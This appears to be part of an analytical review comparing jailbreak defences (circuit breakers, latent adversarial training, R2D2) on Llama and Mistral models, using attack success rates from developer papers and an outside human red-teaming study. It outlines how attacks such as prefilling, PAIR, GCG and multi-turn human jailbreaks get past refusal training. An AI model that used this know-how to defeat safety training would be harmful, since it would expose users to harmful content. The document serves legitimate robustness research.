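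The overlap is only partial, because Zou and colleagues tested with a generic opening that agrees to the request and restates it, whereas the training answers contain actual harmful content. They note that prefilling specific content can be more effective than a generic opening. The effect on a circuit-breaker model is hard to predict, because specific content is more persuasive but also closer to the text that RR was trained to reroute.

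Refusal training also trains the model in this state through its away loss, −log(1 − p), which lowers the probability p of harmful text. If p were the probability of the whole harmful answer, both p and the loss would be almost zero, and the model would learn almost nothing. The loss is useful only if it applies token by token, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues write the same term for their experiments on removing knowledge from models. When the loss lowers the probability of token 41, the model has read the request and the first 40 tokens of the harmful answer. A prefilling attack with a 40-token opening puts the model in the same position.

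Their results for Llama 3 are consistent with this. Refusal training alone reduced the success rate of prefilling from 48.8 to 13.5 per cent, while the success rate of PAIR, which has no such overlap, rose from 8.9 to 14.3 per cent. However, the refusals in the training data all start at the beginning of the answer, so the model learns to avoid the next harmful token without being shown how to change course partway through an answer.

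### Attacks further from the training

PAIR and TAP-T are the clearest examples of distant attacks, because they do not optimise for a fixed opening. A model may answer their reworded requests in a tone quite unlike the blunt harmful answers in its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues found signs of this weakness in their own manual tests. Their hardened Llama 3 was relatively difficult to jailbreak, but they could still do so by presenting a harmful question as an interest in history.

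AutoDAN falls in between. For both R2D2 and RT-EAT-LAT, it is distant in its prompts and near in its objective.

Many-shot prompting alone would be far from LAT's training, because the harmful examples sit in the prompt and LAT's losses apply only to the answer. But Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with GCG, whose objective is familiar from LAT's training, so their low attack success rates can't show that LAT handles many-shot prompting alone. The attack may be closer to RR's training, because the rerouting loss also covers the user's words and a many-shot prompt consists largely of harmful questions and answers. Zou and colleagues did not include many-shot prompting in their main tests.

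RR's developers included two attacks that fit poorly into the usual families. For the multilingual attack, they translated each request into six languages, including Mandarin, Italian, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the model's answers back into English for grading. RR can only help here if the model represents harmful content in much the same way across languages. For the activation-space attack, they computed a direction from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and added it to the output of ten middle layers while the model answered. This resembles LAT's adversary, which disturbs the activations at four layers, but it uses one fixed direction for all requests, whereas LAT's adversary searches for a new perturbation each time. LAT's developers did not test this attack.

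### Attacks used for tuning

Zou and colleagues used ready-made HarmBench cases to choose RR's hyperparameters, but they do not name the attacks behind those cases when they describe this step. Human-written jailbreaks and TAP-T's transferred prompts are the most likely candidates, because neither needs access to the model, and both appear in the final results.

Tuning on validation requests follows HarmBench's rules, so the test requests were new, but some of the attack methods probably were not. Choosing among a few values can't teach a model to recognise a particular style of prompt, but it can favour the setting that happens to do best against the attacks used for tuning. That would make the reported success rates for those attacks too low, though probably only slightly, since only α differed between Mistral and Llama 3.

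Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT without naming the tests they used to choose ε. If those tests were the attacks they later reported, the published rates have the same bias.

### What narrow robustness looks like

R2D2 shows how a model behaves when its training covers one attack thoroughly. Raw success rates can mislead here, because some attacks succeed far more often than others on undefended models. A fairer measure is the share of an attack's original success that survives the hardening:

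s(g) = ASR of attack g on the hardened model / ASR of attack g on the undefended model

If an attack succeeds on 80 per cent of requests before hardening and 20 per cent afterwards, its surviving share is 25 per cent. A share above 100 per cent means the training made the attack more effective, as refusal training did for PAIR on Llama 3.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, from Zou and colleagues' comparison of R2D2 with Mistral 7B Instruct v2. The surviving share is calculated from those rates.

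| Attack | Mistral Instruct v2 | R2D2 | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 9% |
| Translated requests | 34.1 | 4.7 | 14% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 18% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 23% |
| Plain requests | 57.8 | 16.5 | 29% |
| Activation-space attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 42% |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 49% |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 50% |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 | 80% |
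| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 86% |

R2D2 almost eliminated GCG's success but barely affected PAIR and TAP-T. It affected AutoDAN, which shares GCG's objective but not its strings, much more like GCG than like PAIR. Prefilling kept half its success, probably because R2D2's away loss lowers only the probability of the affirmative target, the opening that a prefilling attacker writes into the answer for the model.

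Overlap with the training does not explain every result in the table. The embedding-space attack minimises the same loss as GCG, yet it kept half of its success against R2D2, so R2D2 seems to have learned to resist strings of real tokens more than the objective itself. R2D2 also resisted human-written jailbreaks and translated requests well, though neither has any obvious overlap with its training. This may be partly because it refuses more in general. It refused 10.6 per cent of 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, while Mistral Instruct v2 refused 2.0 per cent.

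The undefended model is a separate fine-tune, so the gap between the two models on plain requests, 57.8 against 16.5 per cent, reflects their other differences as well as the adversarial training. The earlier HarmBench comparison provides a check because Zephyr 7B and R2D2 share a base model. Measured against Zephyr, the surviving share is 8 per cent for GCG and 82 per cent for PAIR, almost the same as in the table, so the mismatched baseline does not explain the contrast between the two attacks.

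The gains spread further in Sheshadri and colleagues' version of R2D2, where the baseline is the same Llama 2 model before hardening.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | R2D2 on Llama 2 | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GCG | 16.8 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 2.6 | 13% |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 7.3 | 26% |
| PAIR | 17.7 | 6.5 | 37% |

These rates come from the StrongREJECT grader. HarmBench's classifier gave higher rates but ranked the attacks in the same order, with surviving shares of 7 per cent for GCG and 46 per cent for PAIR.

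Several differences could explain the wider gains. Llama 2 Chat already refused every plain harmful request, so the training could build on a strong tendency to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe R2D2 as an addition to their refusal training, which uses full harmful answers, so their away loss probably reached further into the answer than the original R2D2's did. This would help most against prefilling, where the share of attacks that still succeeded fell from 49 to 26 per cent. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so the results can't show how much each contributed, but they do show that knowing a model was trained against GCG is not enough to predict how narrow its robustness will be.

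### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is the surviving share of a far attack minus that of a near attack, in percentage points:

gap = s(far) − s(near)

PAIR is the far attack for all three kinds of model because it overlaps with none of their training and both developers tested it. The near attack depends on how the model was trained, so it is GCG for R2D2 and RT-EAT-LAT, and prefilling for RR.

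| R2D2 comparison | Near: GCG | Far: PAIR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, against Instruct v2 | 9% | 86% | 77 points |
| Mistral, against Zephyr | 8% | 82% | 74 points |
| Llama 2, StrongREJECT grader | 4% | 37% | 33 points |
| Llama 2, HarmBench classifier | 7% | 46% | 39 points |

A large gap means that the defence works mainly against attacks close to its training. A small gap is a good result only if the near attack's surviving share is also small, because a defence that did nothing would leave both shares at 100 per cent, a gap of zero.

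The gap becomes unreliable when the undefended model already resists one of the attacks. In Zou and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN succeeded on only 3.7 per cent of requests to the original Llama 3, so a drop to zero gives almost no information about the hardening. PAIR succeeded on 18.7 per cent of requests to that model in their tests and 8.9 per cent in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. Both figures are low enough for a handful of extra successes to move the surviving share by several points, and the two teams used different graders.

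## How did the models do in their developers' own tests?

In 2024, Zou et al. and Sheshadri et al. both reported large drops in attack success rates on models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In both papers, PAIR was the attack that kept most of its original success, and it has no overlap with either training method. In the LAT results on Llama 3, most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling came from ordinary refusal training, which involves no adversary.

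### Circuit breakers on Mistral and Llama 3

Zou and colleagues tested the models on plain HarmBench requests and nine attacks. They took some of the strongest attacks from earlier work and added translation, prefilling, the embedding-space attack and the activation-space attack. They did not test many-shot prompting. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after RR training, and the surviving share calculated from them.

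| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral with RR | Surviving share | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with RR | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8 | 4.9 | 8% | 12.4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 9% | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 17.5 | 20% | 17.4 | 2.1 | 12% |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 34% | 18.7 | 7.5 | 40% |
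| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 13% | 44.5 | 2.5 | 6% |
| Translated requests | 34.1 | 7.3 | 21% | 19.3 | 3.5 | 18% |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 5% | 84.9 | 3.3 | 4% |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 17% | 80.4 | 9.6 | 12% |
| Activation-space attack | 73.7 | 6.2 | 8% | 91.2 | 8.7 | 10% |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 13% | 38.1 | 3.8 | 10% |

PAIR's success rate fell by 66 per cent on Mistral and 60 per cent on Llama 3. The success rate of every other attack fell by at least 78 per cent on both models. For TAP-T, a close relative of PAIR, it fell by 80 per cent on Mistral and 88 per cent on Llama 3. TAP-T's drop was probably larger than PAIR's partly because its prompts, unlike PAIR's, do not adapt to the hardened model's replies.

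On Llama 3, the embedding-space and activation-space attacks succeeded slightly more often than PAIR, but they require the model's weights. Of the attacks in the table that need only chat access, PAIR worked best against both hardened models.

RR's generalization gap between prefilling (the near attack) and PAIR (the far attack) is 28 points on Mistral and 36 on Llama 3, calculated from unrounded shares. R2D2's gap in the same tests was 77 points. RR's protection is therefore much less narrow than R2D2's, though PAIR still kept a far larger share of its success against RR than prefilling did.

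For several attacks, Mistral is a more demanding test than Llama 3. The original Mistral answered more than half of the plain requests, and AutoDAN succeeded against it 93.4 per cent of the time, so a fall to zero is a large improvement. AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks rarely succeeded against the original Llama 3, which left little room for improvement.

Prefilling, the embedding-space attack and the activation-space attack all need more than chat access, and they make up two thirds of the original Llama 3 model's total. Without them, the average still falls by 86 per cent, from 17.8 per cent for the original model to 2.4 per cent for the defended one, so the headline reduction of 90 per cent does not depend on them.

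Zou and colleagues give one figure per model and attack, with no estimate of uncertainty. Their results for single languages differ by multiples of about 0.4 percentage points, which suggests a test list of about 240 requests. At that size, PAIR's 7.5 per cent on Llama 3 would be 18 requests. If we treat the list as a random sample of possible requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be about 5 to 11 per cent. Even with a score of zero, the underlying rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent.

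### Translation, images and tool use

Results for translated requests varied widely between languages, which the average does not show. The original Mistral answered 50.7 per cent of requests in each of Mandarin, Italian and Ukrainian, and RR cut these rates to between 6.6 and 9.1 per cent. In Thai the rate fell only from 31.2 to 12.8 per cent, which is 41 per cent of the original rate. On Llama 3, RR reduced the rates in all six languages to between 2.9 and 5.0 per cent.

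Earlier studies had found that translating requests into languages with little training data was a stronger attack than translating them into languages with more, but Zou and colleagues did not. In Zulu, the original Mistral gave harmful answers to only 6.6 per cent of requests, and the original Llama 3 to 4.6 per cent. Zou and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Models of this size may write Zulu too poorly to produce an answer that a grader would judge harmful after translation back into English.

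Zou and colleagues also applied RR to a model that accepts images and to a Llama 3 agent that calls functions, such as one that sends an email. They added image data to the training of the first and function-calling data to the training of the second, so these results do not show that text-only training carries over to images or tools.

Zou and colleagues tested image attacks on 133 harmful pairs of a picture and a prompt. The attack slightly changes the picture's pixels, within a fixed bound, to make the model begin its answer affirmatively. They labelled the answers by hand and found that RR reduced the attack's success rate from 91.0 to 14.3 per cent. With a safety instruction in the prompt instead, the rate was 96.2 per cent.

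To test agents, RR's developers wrote 100 requests for harmful function calls and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results, because HarmBench's classifier had not been trained to grade function calls. The attack forces the model's answer to begin with the name of a function, much as prefilling forces an opening sentence. RR reduced the attack's success rate from 82 to 14 per cent, which is 17 per cent of the original rate. For ordinary prefilling on the text-only version, RR left 4 per cent of the original rate.

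### Probes trained on the same data

RR changes the activations that lead to harmful text. Zou and colleagues also tried a method that only reads the activations, without changing the model. They trained a small classifier, called a harmfulness probe, to tell activations on the circuit breaker set from activations on the retain set. The probe checks each token as the model writes it, and if it flags one, the program stops the model and replaces the answer with a refusal.

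The developers tried a linear probe and a small neural network, and set the threshold so that the system refused harmless requests about as often as the RR model did. The table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, across plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, TAP-T, GCG and the embedding-space attack.

| Model | Original | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
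| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

RR did best on average, but on Mistral the neural-network probe beat it against human-written jailbreaks and the embedding-space attack. It therefore seems that any method that can recognise harmful text from the model's activations could achieve much of the gain. The comparison favours the probes, though, because the attacks did not try to avoid detection. An attacker who has the weights could also run the model without the probe.

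### Cygnet

The figures for Cygnet, the Llama 3 model that combines circuit breakers with unpublished methods, were 0.0 per cent in nine of the ten conditions, including PAIR, and 7.9 per cent under the embedding-space attack. They averaged 0.8 per cent, against 38.1 per cent for the original Llama 3.

Zou and colleagues call this a reduction of roughly two orders of magnitude, although the averages differ by a factor of about 48. With RR alone, PAIR still succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time, so the unpublished methods presumably account for the zero. The figure is best read as a company's claim about its own closed model.

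### Latent adversarial training on Llama 3 and Llama 2

Sheshadri and colleagues tested plain requests and five attacks, but not AutoDAN. The figures after the ± signs below are standard errors across the three training runs for each hardened model. They measure variation between training runs, but not how much the results would change with a different list of requests. The original model did not need retraining, so it has a single figure for each attack. All rates are percentages from the StrongREJECT grader.

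| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training only | RT-EAT-LAT | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 ± 1.0 | 3.3 ± 1.0 | 37% |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 2.1 | 14% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 ± 1.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 5% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 | 0% |

Against the hardened model, PAIR again kept the largest share of its original success rate. That share is uncertain because PAIR rarely worked on the original model. Changing the hardened model's rate by one standard error in either direction puts the share between 26 and 48 per cent. Prefilling had the highest success rate against the hardened model, at 6.8 per cent.

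On Llama 2 they also tested RT-EAT, which has no latent stage.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Original | Refusal training only | RT-EAT | RT-EAT-LAT | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.0 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | – |
| PAIR | 17.7 | 12.2 ± 5.3 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 14% |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 10.6 ± 3.9 | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 10% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 11.1 ± 5.6 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 7% |
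| GCG | 16.8 | 21.0 ± 10.4 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 4% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 10.2 ± 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

On Llama 2, the generalization gap between GCG and PAIR is 10 points. R2D2's gap was 33 points on the same base model with the same grader, so broader adversarial training produced broader robustness in this case. On Llama 3, the gap for RT-EAT-LAT is about 32 points, largely because PAIR's success rate was already low before the training.

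### How much refusal training contributes

RT-EAT-LAT is refusal training with two adversarial stages on top, so its total improvement includes whatever refusal training achieves by itself. Write a₀ for an attack's success rate on the original model, a₁ for its rate after refusal training alone, and a₂ for its rate on the final model. The share of the total fall that refusal training brings about is

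share = (a₀ − a₁) / (a₀ − a₂)

For GCG on Llama 3, this is (19.7 − 3.9) / (19.7 − 0.9) = 15.8 / 18.8, or 84 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for every attack, with falls in percentage points.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Total fall | From refusal training | From the adversarial stages | Refusal training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 100% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 93% |
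| GCG | 18.8 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 84% |
| Prefilling | 42.0 | 35.3 | 6.7 | 84% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 13.2 | 3.3 | 80% |
| PAIR | 5.6 | −5.4 | 11.0 | −96% |

Refusal training accounted for at least four fifths of the total fall in success rate for every attack except PAIR. It raised PAIR's success rate, which the adversarial stages then lowered by 11.0 points, leaving it 5.6 points below its level before refusal training.

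This way of counting understates the effect of the adversarial stages on attacks where refusal training had already removed most of the successes. The adversarial stages removed 77 per cent of the remaining successes for both GCG (from 3.9 to 0.9) and PAIR (from 14.3 to 3.3), and 50 per cent for prefilling. However, they prevented far fewer successful attacks with GCG than with PAIR.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not explain why refusal training raised PAIR's success rate. The harmful requests used in training are blunt, unlike PAIR's, so the model may have learned to rely more on bluntness when deciding what to refuse. The rise could also be partly noise, since PAIR's results depend on what a second language model happens to write, and the original model's result has no error estimate. On Llama 2, refusal training lowered PAIR's success rate from 17.7 to 12.2 per cent.

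The pattern for GCG does not hold for Llama 2 either. Refusal training alone left GCG's success rate slightly higher than before, at 21.0 per cent, and the three runs differed widely (standard error 10.4). Refusal training accounted for 69 per cent of the total fall in prefilling's success rate and 36 per cent of the fall in PAIR's.

Llama 2 Chat already refused every plain request, so refusal training had less room to improve it and made it slightly worse on those requests. The loss that protects ordinary behaviour also differs between versions. The Llama 2 version learns to reproduce UltraChat's answers, which may weaken the model's existing tendency to refuse. The published results can't separate these explanations, but they do show that the 84 per cent figure applies to one model and should not be generalised to the method.

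### The embedding stage and the latent stage

Sheshadri and colleagues do not report a Llama 3 model trained with only refusal training and the embedding-space stage. RT-EAT-LAT adds both adversaries to refusal training at once, so the 11.0 points gained against PAIR could come from either adversary or from the combination.

The Llama 2 results do show the effect of each stage separately, and the embedding stage reduced attack success more. Adding it to refusal training cut PAIR's success rate from 12.2 to 3.0 per cent and GCG's from 21.0 to 1.9 per cent. Adding the latent stage then cut these rates to 2.5 and 0.7 per cent. In the decomposition above, the latent stage accounts for 3 per cent of the total fall for PAIR, 6 per cent for prefilling and 7 per cent for GCG.

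Most of these last steps are smaller than the variation between training runs. The difference is 0.5 points for PAIR, with a standard error of about 1.3, and 1.4 points for prefilling, with a standard error of 2.5. Only the GCG difference, 1.2 points, is more than twice its standard error of 0.5, and even that is based on only three runs per model. The table is consistent with a small benefit from latent perturbations, but it doesn't establish one for PAIR or prefilling.

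RT-EAT-LAT is the model that outsiders download and test as the product of latent adversarial training, but on Llama 2 a model trained without latent perturbations would have done nearly as well.

### Targeted against untargeted perturbations

Untargeted LAT's weakness against prefilling and GCG is indirect evidence that the latent stage has some effect on Llama 3. Sheshadri and colleagues changed only the latent adversary's goal, which should have made no difference if the embedding stage had produced all the improvement.

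Either a targeted latent adversary helps against these attacks, or an untargeted one interferes with the protection from the other stages. Testing a Llama 3 model without the latent stage would have shown which.

Against PAIR, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one or slightly worse, so the adversarial stages' large contribution there doesn't seem to require a latent adversary that aims for particular harmful answers.

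### What the protection cost

Both teams measured general ability with MT-Bench and MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, scored by the percentage of correct answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used a version of MT-Bench with one turn per conversation, so the table gives MT-Bench results as relative changes.

| Hardened model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in MT-Bench score |
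|---|---|---|---|
| RR (Mistral) | 59.1 | 58.9 | −0.9% |
| RR (Llama 3) | 65.6 | 65.0 | −0.6% |
| RT-EAT-LAT (Llama 2) | 46.4 | 45.4 | −7.4% |
| RT-EAT-LAT (Llama 3) | 63.8 | 61.3 | −1.2% |

RR lowered the models' scores very little on these measures. Among the six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the largest drop was on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage. Mistral fell by 2.2 points on it and Llama 3 by 1.8. Small gains on four of the other benchmarks nearly offset Mistral's loss, and its average stayed at 65.4. Llama 3 improved on only one other benchmark, by 0.8 points, and its average fell by half a point.

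RT-EAT-LAT reduced general performance more. On Llama 3 it lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points, with a standard error of 0.9, while refusal training alone did not lower it. On Llama 2, most of the fall in MT-Bench came with the latent stage. Sheshadri and colleagues report scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.632 after refusal training, 0.622 after the embedding stage and 0.586 after the latent stage. The latent stage slightly improved the MMLU score. It also slightly raised the rate at which the model answered harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, from 94.4 to 96.2 per cent. Because the latent stage added so little to robustness on Llama 2, a developer could reasonably leave it out.

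The RR variants that Zou and colleagues tried also show a trade-off between robustness and ability. The researchers averaged success rates over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, TAP-T, transferred GCG strings, prefilling and the activation-space attack.

| Variant | Average success rate | Result of the standard RR recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, every training example keeps its request | 5.8 | 2.5 |
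| Llama 3, no refusals in the retain set | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3, rerouting towards random positive directions | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Mistral, rerouting towards one fixed random direction | 2.8 | 7.0 |

The two variants in the table that were more robust than the standard recipe also had lower MT-Bench scores (for Mistral, 7.1 against 7.5), and Zou and colleagues accepted a somewhat higher attack success rate to avoid this drop. The six attacks in the table don't include PAIR, RR's largest remaining weakness, so it is unclear whether a different variant would have resisted PAIR better.

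### Why the two sets of figures can't be ranked

Both papers start from Llama 3 8B Instruct, but their results are hard to compare directly because the two teams got very different results from the unhardened model. GCG succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time against RR and 0.9 per cent against RT-EAT-LAT. Prefilling succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time against RR and 6.8 per cent against RT-EAT-LAT.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original, RR tests | Original, LAT tests | Surviving share, RR | Surviving share, RT-EAT-LAT |
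|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4 | 8.6 | 10% | 0% |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 8.9 | 40% | 37% |
| GCG | 44.5 | 19.7 | 6% | 5% |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 48.8 | 4% | 14% |

Against the same starting model, GCG and PAIR both succeeded more than twice as often in Zou and colleagues' tests. The difference must come from the grader, the requests, or how the attacks were set up and how long they ran. Any of these could also change the hardened models' attack success rates by more than the few points that separate them.

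Surviving shares correct for part of this, and on PAIR and GCG they are almost equal. The correction is incomplete because grading errors do not shrink in proportion to the success rate. If prefilling really succeeds on 45 per cent of requests before hardening and 3 per cent afterwards, the surviving share is 7 per cent. If the grader wrongly counts some harmless answers as harmful, and this adds four points to each rate, the recorded rates are 49 and 7 per cent, and the share doubles to 14 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of their grader's verdicts by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the recorded successes were false positives. Their prefilling results could therefore look like the ones in the table even if RT-EAT-LAT resisted prefilling as well as RR did.

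## How do the two compare when outsiders test them side by side?

The developers' figures do not show whether RR or RT-EAT-LAT is more robust, because the two teams got very different results from the same unhardened Llama 3. An outside team can avoid this problem by running the same attacks on both models, with the same requests and grader. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, did this in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Six automated attacks rarely succeeded against either model, with no clear difference between the two. People who chatted with the models over several turns got harmful answers to half of the requests from RR and three quarters from RT-EAT-LAT.

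### Six automated attacks under one protocol

Li and colleagues tested four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct: RR, LAT (their name for RT-EAT-LAT), Cygnet and DERTA. DERTA's developers trained it to refuse partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start. Li and colleagues excluded defences trained against one particular attack, such as R2D2. They used the 240 HarmBench test requests outside the copyright category and gave every model the same one-line system prompt.

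The comparison used GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN and PAIR, plus two attacks that neither developer had used. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to vary human-written jailbreak templates and keeps the variants that work. In the zero-shot attack, a language model writes test prompts from a description of the harmful behaviour, without seeing the target's replies. All six attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings. GPT-4o graded the answers using HarmBench's grading instructions, and a person then checked the ones it flagged as harmful.

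The table gives success rates in per cent. The developers' own figures for Llama 3 stand beside the Scale AI figures where both exist.

| Attack | RR, Scale AI | RR, developers | LAT, Scale AI | LAT, developers | DERTA, Scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 29.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 35.0 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8 | – | 0.0 | – | 34.2 |
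| PAIR | 5.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 29.6 |
| Zero-shot | 1.7 | – | 3.8 | – | 16.2 |

The results for RR and LAT, converted into numbers of requests, are almost identical. GCG succeeded against each model on 7 of 240 requests, and PAIR succeeded on 13 against RR and 14 against LAT. Over all six attacks, each model gave 30 harmful answers in 1,440 attempts, or 2.1 per cent. The largest difference on a single attack was on the zero-shot attack, which succeeded on 4 requests against RR and 9 against LAT. AutoDAN, AutoPrompt and GPTFuzzer together succeeded 6 times against RR and never against LAT.

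In the developers' own tests, GCG and PAIR both succeeded less often against LAT than against circuit breakers. That advantage disappeared under the shared protocol, mainly because LAT's attack success rates were higher than its developers had reported, by about five requests for GCG and six for PAIR. Either a different grader or HarmBench's requests with supporting passages could account for increases of that size.

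Li and colleagues give no figures for the unhardened Llama 3, so the share of each attack's success that survives hardening can't be calculated. DERTA, which starts from the same model, is a partial substitute. Every attack succeeded against it on at least 16 per cent of requests, so the low rates for RR and LAT are not due to attacks that failed to run properly.

The table may not reflect the human review. Li and colleagues write that they counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4o and the human reviewer agreed, and that GPT-4o had flagged 464 answers before the review, which was too many. The successes in the table also total 464, with 30 for RR, 30 for LAT and 404 for DERTA. This suggests that the table gives GPT-4o's verdicts before review. If so, the true rates are somewhat lower for all three models.

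### The ensemble score

An attacker who fails with one method can try another, so Li and colleagues also report an ensemble score. It counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks breaks it:

ASR_ensemble = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[at least one attack succeeds on request i]

The ensemble score is at least the best single attack's rate and at most the sum of all the rates, depending on how many of the same requests the attacks break. For DERTA, the best single attack reached 35.0 per cent and the ensemble 68.3 per cent, so the attacks broke largely different requests.

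The ensemble broke RR on 20 requests (8.3 per cent) and LAT on 24 (10.0 per cent). Each model gave 30 harmful answers, but RR's came from fewer requests. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so it is not evidence that RR is more robust.

The ensemble's success rate is an upper bound only for these six attacks at these settings, although Li and colleagues call it an upper bound on the success of automated attacks. Another attack, or one of the six with a better search, could succeed on requests where all six failed.

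### The human red teamers

Li and colleagues then had human red teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave) attack the same four models on the same 240 requests. Most had tested at least three leading language models before their release. They worked only through a chat window, where they could send as many messages as they liked and switch between three settings for the randomness of the model's answers. They could not see the model's internals or write the start of its answers.

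A request went through the following steps.

1. One red teamer had at most 30 minutes to get a harmful answer, and then rated the attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful.
2. After a partial success, a second red teamer started again from scratch, also with 30 minutes and without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked each full success against HarmBench's grading instructions. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried, and a second reviewer judged that attempt.
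4. GPT-4o graded every approved conversation, and the team discarded any that it did not judge harmful.

The final step, a GPT-4o filter, makes the human results conservative. It accepted 88.4 per cent of the approved jailbreaks against RR and 88.7 per cent of those against LAT. Without it, the success rates would have been about 58 and 85 per cent instead of the published 51.7 and 75.4.

| Model | Automated ensemble | Human red teamers | Gap in points | Average minutes per successful jailbreak |
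|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3 | 51.7 | 43 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 | 65 | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 68.3 | 87.9 | 20 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 (developers' tests) | 70.4 | – | 16.5 |

Human red teamers' success rate exceeded that of the ensemble of six automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three open models. For LAT, red teamers succeeded on 181 requests and the automated attacks on 24, so on at least 157 requests a person succeeded where all six automated attacks failed. The same calculation gives at least 104 requests for RR.

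Cygnet is closed, so Li and colleagues took its automated attack results from Zou and colleagues' paper. Those tests may have used a different system prompt, so they are only roughly comparable with the results from human attackers. Even so, the contrast is large, with people breaking Cygnet on 169 of the 240 requests.

Automated scores therefore only partly predicted the human results. DERTA was the weakest of the four models in both kinds of test. Cygnet did better than RR in the automated tests but worse in the human ones. RR and LAT were within two points of each other in the automated tests but 24 points apart in the human ones. An ensemble score of 8 or 10 per cent also did not show how often a determined person would succeed.

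### How far the human results can be compared

Li and colleagues warn that the human and automated success rates aren't directly comparable. The automated attacks had one turn, while the human attackers had as many as they could fit into 30 minutes. Of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench requests, 91.6 per cent took more than one turn. GCG and AutoPrompt needed the model's weights, which the human attackers did not have. Human attackers are limited by working time rather than computing power, and human testing costs far more. The grading order also differed, with GPT-4o grading first for the automated attacks and last for the human ones. The design can't separate the effect of human skill from that of having several turns.

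The study could understate or overstate the risk from real attackers. An attacker who wants one particular piece of harmful information could spend much longer than half an hour on it or recruit more people. But a company could limit how many messages a user may send, and the study did not limit its red teamers this way.

The comparison between RR and LAT within the human arm has fewer of these problems, since the rules were the same for both models. The 24-point gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain it. Differences between the attackers might explain part of it, since Li and colleagues used a changing group of at least six people per model and note that their skill varied. The red teamers also seem to have had more practice by the time they attacked LAT, because their comments comparing each model with earlier ones suggest that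 they worked on RR first and LAT last. But order can't be the whole explanation, because they seem to have attacked DERTA second and broke it most often.

The two models also responded differently to attacks. Red teamers reported that RR tended to break off into gibberish, which forced them to restart the conversation or go back to an earlier point, while LAT cut its answers short and then refused to continue. Restarting takes time, so a 30-minute limit may favour RR. The average times fit this reading. Fewer attempts succeeded against RR than against LAT, but those that did took less time, perhaps because people broke RR either quickly or not at all.

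### Later tests of the released models

Later papers used RR or LAT as a baseline for a new defence or a target for a new attack. Most tested only one of the two, so a comparison has to draw on results from different papers.

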